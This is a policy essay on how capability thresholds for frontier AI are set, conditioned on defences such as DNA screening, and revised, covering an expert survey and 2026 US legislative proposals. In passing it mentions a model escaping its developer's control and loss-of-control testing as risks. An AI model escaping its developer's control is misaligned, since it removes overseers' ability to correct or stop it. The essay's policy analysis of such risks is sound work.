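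The argument about timing also supports limits. If restrictions can delay a capability by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, they are a poor substitute for resilience, but society has to build its defences in those months. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think restricting access might help in the short run and voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, so their disagreement with Toner is small in practice. An article in Lawfare takes a similar middle position on government review, calling it probably necessary but unlikely to improve safety if the standards are obscure and the legal authority is in doubt.

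Society's defences are harder to rely on in biology than in computing. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act on all three whether or not AI is involved. But software companies learned to defend themselves by suffering many attacks, and they could repair most of the damage. Epidemics are too harmful to learn from in this way. Defences against a rare catastrophe have to be in place beforehand, and if they aren't, a limit on the model may be the only protection available at the time.

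Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is often lacking because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, at which the US federal government has a poor record, while restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the president. They also count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but without public funding, hospitals and schools will have to pay. A regulator can't responsibly relax a threshold because of defences that it hopes others will pay for.

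### Conditions tied to a measured defence

A rule could set a strict default threshold and a looser one that applies while a particular defence passes a test. In the four-stage example, the default threshold might be a 7.5% chance that attackers complete the other three stages, rising to 15% once tests showed that screening had halved their chance of getting materials.

The nearest existing rule regulates DNA rather than AI models. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the White House's policy of 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or machines that make it. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen their orders and report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards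 and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

NIST's tests could provide the measurement that a two-level AI threshold needs, but the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening, so the average detection rate among certified suppliers would be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who buys from an uncertified one. A regulator would have to measure how often a determined buyer succeeds anywhere in the market.

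NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills would move in that direction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, as have DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A rule that relaxed AI thresholds when screening improved would give the AI companies a commercial reason to help pay for screening. An attacker can also order from abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American requirements could spread screening worldwide because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

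Defences can also get worse. Monrad and colleagues report that in six months, new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces of DNA had meant that screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate. They accept that screening might one day become less useful than they had hoped. The looser threshold should therefore lapse if a defence fails its test or if nobody runs the test, which could happen because NIST's duties under the policy depend on funding. The looser threshold should also apply only to models that stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can tighten access again.

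### Reviews and staged release

Periodic reviews are easier to write into law, and the screening policy already includes one at least every four years. NTI recommends a review every two years for the rules that Congress would require. Both intervals are long for a field in which what a defence needs to do can change within six months. A rule could keep the regular review and add triggers for an earlier one, such as a failed test of a defence, a serious incident, or an open-weight model that reaches the threshold.

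Companies have most often used separate thresholds for different release conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI did the same with Astra's most advanced cyber functions, and planned to extend access from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach fits well with building resilience, because a model that is too dangerous for the public while defences are weak can still help the people who strengthen them.

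But neither company tied the next stage of release to the state of those defences. In May, Anthropic said it would make models like Mythos Preview generally available once it had much stronger safeguards, but it didn't say how many of the flaws maintainers should have repaired by then. A regulator could add such a condition, for example by allowing general release once owners had repaired 80% of the confirmed serious flaws in a list of widely used programs, or after six months, whichever came first.

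The deadline is necessary because an open-weight model would eventually make the restriction pointless, and because small hospitals and schools, which rarely get early access, also need good defensive tools. The regulator would have to set the list in advance, or a company could raise the percentage by reporting fewer flaws. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so under this rule Mythos Preview would have remained restricted to defenders.

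## Who sets thresholds and how they are revised

Someone has to write conditions like these, check whether they hold and change them when they turn out to be wrong. A legislature, an agency, a standards body, a company or a panel of experts could do any of these jobs, but none would do all three well.

### Five bodies that could decide

Setting a threshold involves deciding how much harm society will accept, which is a question of values, and which capability would cause more harm than that, which is mostly a technical question. The table roughly compares the bodies that could make these decisions.

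| Body | Knowledge of models | Independence from developers | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low | Moderate, because companies lobby it | Usually a year or more | High |
| Agency | Depends on its staff and access | Moderate to high | Months | Comes from the law that created it |
| Standards body | High | Low to moderate | Usually years | Limited |
| Company | Highest, for its own models | None | Days or weeks | Low |
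| Expert panel | High in its members' fields | High, if members have no financial ties | Weeks or months | Limited |

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much harm is acceptable, because voters can replace their members. But they are too slow to keep choosing tests and pass marks. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions are too slow.

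An agency can hire specialists and see confidential data, but its independence does little good if it can't check what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and who want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Anderljung and colleagues warned that an agency that relies on industry expertise may come to favour industry, and that politicians could abuse the power to restrict AI development.

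Standards bodies are good at specifying how to run a test because they bring together engineers who have run similar ones. However, many of these engineers work for the affected companies. Standards bodies also usually work by consensus, so a few reluctant members can delay a decision, and they have no mandate to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

Companies know their own models best. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting them to design their own risk management for this reason, while government bodies verify their claims. Companies can also revise thresholds quickly, but they can loosen them as quickly as they tighten them.

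An independent panel has expertise and no commercial stake in where the threshold is set, but it can usually only advise. For example, the AI Act's scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a model but can't designate it as posing systemic risk.

### What 166 experts wanted

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts who should make these decisions. The survey invited 268 members of a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside that network. Of the 379 people invited, 166 (43.8%) took part in September and October 2024, and 116 completed the survey. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so a mean of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree".

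| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks. This option is easy to agree with because it leaves nobody out and the statement didn't specify who would decide if the members disagreed. The survey's example of governments and companies deciding together was governments setting outer limits and companies setting their own thresholds within them, which is close to how the EU's Code of Practice works. The mean of almost zero could reflect indifference or a split between supporters and opponents.

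The respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56, the highest mean in the survey), that governments could enforce (1.46), and that came with a justification (1.42) and an allowance for uncertainty (1.38). They also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47). Schuett and colleagues interpreted this as frequently updated, but some respondents may have taken it to mean that a threshold should never need updating. International harmonisation was somewhat less popular (1.14).

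Support for numerical thresholds was much weaker, at 0.62, and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. This fits badly with the desire for verification, because an outsider can check whether a model passed a test in 3 of 10 attempts, but honest experts may disagree about whether it gives "significant" help.

Conflicts of interest were the respondents' greatest worry. They agreed strongly that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). They also expected Goodhart's law to apply (1.20), meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. These concerns may be why they preferred accredited third parties to check whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Auditors who did not need accreditation scored only 0.46.

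Respondents who worked in the private sector, about a fifth of the sample, were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else). They were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), which others tended to support (0.70). Both differences match the companies' interests, although people in industry may also know more about what such rules would cost.

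The survey shows only what experts thought in 2024. It didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suggested to respondents that they are. Still, the experts rejected company control by a wide margin, even as a temporary arrangement. At the end of 2026, companies continued to set nearly all the capability thresholds in use.

### Six ways to revise a threshold

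A regulator will get some thresholds wrong, and others will become wrong as technology changes. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) write in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems that legislators had in mind. They also expect legislators to leave it out unless someone argues for it. The final version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, adjusted for inflation but had no other way to update its definitions.

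The most legitimate way to revise a threshold is to pass a new law. New York did this in March 2026, when it replaced its definition of a frontier model with California's before the original had taken effect. A legislature can change anything this way, including the duties a threshold triggers, but it needs the time and votes to pass the law.

A legislature can instead give an agency the power to amend the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. As Maldonado notes, the article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

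A scheduled review makes someone reconsider the threshold at fixed intervals. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so an outdated threshold may stay in place after a review.

An automatic formula lets a threshold change without a new decision. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a compute threshold could fall as newer models do better on standard benchmarks, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. For example, if developers could reach a benchmark score with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that took 10^26 a year earlier, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25. But if a developer trained a model on the benchmark's answers and got that score with 10^25, the threshold would fall tenfold and cover many harmless models. Limiting how far the threshold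 can move in a year would reduce the damage.

They also suggest applying the rules only to models more capable than the best ones that testers have shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Unlike a threshold that follows the frontier, this one would rise only when someone produces evidence of safety. But it can be hard to decide which model is more capable. Suppose a cleared model scores 60 in biology and 80 in hacking, and a new one scores 70 and 50. The new model has the lower average, but nobody has shown that a score of 70 in biology is safe. A regulator would have to compare every dangerous ability separately. Anderljung and colleagues also point out that a comparison of size could miss risks created by a better algorithm or dataset.

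Emergency designation brings a particular model under the rules without changing the threshold. The Commission can do this for a model below the EU's compute threshold. By November 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired the scientific panel, and its leaders were discussing how to work with the Act's other advisory bodies.

Of these six methods, only a new law is known to have changed a legal threshold for frontier models by December 2026. New York made that change to match another state's definition, not because evidence had shown the old threshold to be wrong. Maldonado still gives the EU's threshold as 10^25, and California's first set of recommendations is not due until 1 January 2027. The automatic formula and the comparison with known safe models remain proposals. There is therefore little evidence of how well the faster methods work in practice.

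### Three hypothetical failures

Without such evidence, we can compare the methods by imagining how each would handle three different mistakes. In the first, testers find that a small model, far below every compute threshold, can guide novices through making a known pathogen. In the second, several years of trials show that a biological threshold is too cautious, because the models it covers give attackers almost no practical help. In the third, a regulator relaxes a threshold because DNA screening is working, and attackers then find a way around the screening.

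| Method | Dangerous small model | Threshold too cautious | Failed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Too slow | Works, but slowly | Too slow |
| Agency amendment | Takes months and may cover harmless models | Works well | Works if the agency acts quickly |
| Yearly review | Average wait of six months | Works well | Average wait of six months |
| Automatic formula | Probably misses it | Works only if the formula can raise the threshold | Immediate, if tests of the defence feed into the formula |
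| Known safe models | Covers it, if the comparison includes biology | Works well | Wrong until someone reassesses the cleared models |
| Emergency designation | Days or weeks | Doesn't help | Has to name every affected model |

Emergency designation is the best response to the small model, because a compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover hundreds of models that pose no danger. But designation gives a regulator power over a developer, not over copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Rules on publishing weights could help. Anderljung and colleagues considered minimal rules for models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's compute, though their reason was that someone else could train a published model further and take it over the threshold.

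An overcautious threshold is less urgent to fix, so a scheduled review is usually enough. For a quicker remedy, Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting individual models that have not materially contributed to a risk after months of use. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator could reclassify a model as posing no severe risk after about 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of such risk. A year without incidents is good evidence about common harms such as fraud, but almost no evidence about rare catastrophes, because most years would pass without one even if the model were dangerous.

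An automatic formula works best when a defence fails. In the earlier example of a four-stage biological attack, the regulator could raise the threshold from 7.5% to 15% because screening halved the chance of getting materials. If tests show that the screening no longer works, the formula returns the threshold to 7.5% the same day, without anyone having to admit a mistake or win a vote.

A threshold relative to known safe models does worst when screening fails, because testers cleared those models on the assumption that screening worked. The regulator would have to reopen decisions about models that may already have millions of users, and it could identify those decisions only if it had recorded which defences each one depended on.

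### Speed, predictability and the burden of proof

Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a sudden change to a threshold could make a finished model unlawful to release. Arnold and Bernardo list this uncertainty as one of three obstacles to updating thresholds, along with fear that an agency will extend its powers too far and doubt that it has the necessary expertise. They recommend fixed review dates, published criteria, advance notice and a purpose clause in the law that limits what future updates may cover. The clause could, for example, confine updates to the most advanced models in at least one field and to models that substantially increase a named risk. Anderljung and colleagues similarly worried that an agency that keeps a list of dangerous capabilities might gradually extend the list until it overburdened developers.

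These measures make the procedure predictable even when the threshold is not. A regulator can also combine slow and fast methods. It could give six months' notice of a permanent change, but designate a single model immediately for 90 days. The designation would lapse unless the regulator published evidence for keeping it. Companies would face some surprises, but each would be temporary and limited to a named model.

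Many people would require more evidence to loosen a threshold than to tighten it, because companies hold most of the evidence and nearly always benefit from looser rules, and a wrong decision to loosen can kill people. The opposing argument is that officials get blamed for disasters but seldom for lost benefits, so they already have a reason to leave every restriction in place, and a higher burden of proof could make an outdated threshold permanent.

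The regulator can settle this by comparing the costs of each mistake. In the earlier example, a needless delay cost $50 million and a dangerous release cost $1 billion, so a restriction was worthwhile when the chance of danger was above 4.8%. By the same calculation, the regulator should lift the restriction only when it is more than 95% confident that the model is harmless. That bar is high only because a dangerous release costs so much more than a needless delay.

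The break-even chance of danger also changes when a mistake can be undone. Suppose the model runs on its developer's servers and the regulator could restore the safeguards before a wrong decision caused more than $100 million of harm. The break-even chance is then $50 million ÷ ($50 million + $100 million), or 33%. A regulator could reasonably relax the rules for such a model on evidence far too weak to justify publishing its weights.

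Arnold and Bernardo, by contrast, suggest exempting open-source systems by default. Before restricting them, they would require stronger evidence that the systems materially increase a specific risk, that milder measures are not enough, and that the restriction is narrow. When they wrote in April 2025, they considered the benefits of such systems clearly greater than the drawbacks. Their conditions are sensible for a permanent rule but too strict for a short delay before release, because by the time a regulator has gathered that much evidence, the weights may be on thousands of computers.

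A small gap between the two standards also makes decisions more stable. If a regulator both tightened and loosened at 5%, each new test result could reverse the last decision. Tightening above 5% and loosening only below 2% would prevent this, but some restrictions would stay in place a little too long.

### Proposals in the United States

Several proposals in 2026 would change who makes these decisions in the United States. The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties it places on developers would depend on their size and would include independent audits and continuing risk assessments.

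Maldonado's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation decide which models count as frontier models, based on technical evidence about capabilities that could lead to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and in consultation with the private sector. This would be faster than leaving the decision to Congress and would stop state definitions from diverging. The consultation is the weak point, given Anderljung and colleagues' concern that private expertise will tilt rules in industry's favour. They recommend detailed input from academics and civil society as well.

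Applying the definition would also require tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's June proposal for regulation describes preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A federal law that settled preemption first could override the states' thresholds before it had any of its own.

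Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, takes the decision away from agencies. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

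So Congress would set the amount of harm, and a federal court would decide whether a particular model could cause it. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and that the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

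Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI therefore expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Respondents to the 2024 survey trusted this kind of auditor least. Hashim further objects that only Congress could strengthen the rules, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and many state laws would be overridden.

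The bill's reliance on a court protects companies from an administration that wants to punish them, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote it with its own experience of this in mind. Hashim also prefers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research to those of the FRONTIER Act. Because the legal test is the risk itself, a judge could also consider whether a defence had recently failed. But the word "imminent" makes the bill a poor substitute for a capability threshold, which is meant to apply before anyone has begun an attack. A model that could guide a novice through a two-year weapons project might not pose an imminent risk until the project was nearly finished.

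Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it.

Amodei's proposals go further than the bill. In June, he called for mandatory testing in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that measures against the risks could keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI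 development.

Under the November plan, the government could block risky training, which the October bill would make very difficult. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evidence would come from the company's risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. The waiting period also needs a threshold, because someone has to define "much stronger", and a company that wants to move quickly has an incentive to understate the difference between models. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit because large companies can afford embedded evaluators more easily than small ones, but the waiting period would mainly affect the leading companies.

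Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the government limit the pace of development directly. They list four options, from the simplest to the most demanding:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of each company's compute for serving customers (such as 70%) and for published safety research (such as 25%)
- a ban on using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends
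- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company

The second option would leave a company only 5% of its compute for everything else, including unpublished work on more capable models. Auditors would check the shares, and the government would adjust them based on capabilities measured by an index such as Epoch AI's. This is a form of scheduled revision in which the regulator changes how much research a company may do, rather than the capability at which safeguards begin.

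Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if a government could carry it out well. It comes closest to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe, and it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. Their example of a limit is a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%, far higher than any limit regulators accept for aircraft or nuclear plants. They also concede that risk assessment is subjective and therefore easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse. A company's records can show whether it spent 25% of its compute on safety research, but not whether it created a 0.9% or a 1.1% risk last month.

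Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is true only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models. The US government could test it by tracking how the gap between the two countries' models changed after a limit took effect, and could decide in advance how small the gap must be before it relaxes the limit.
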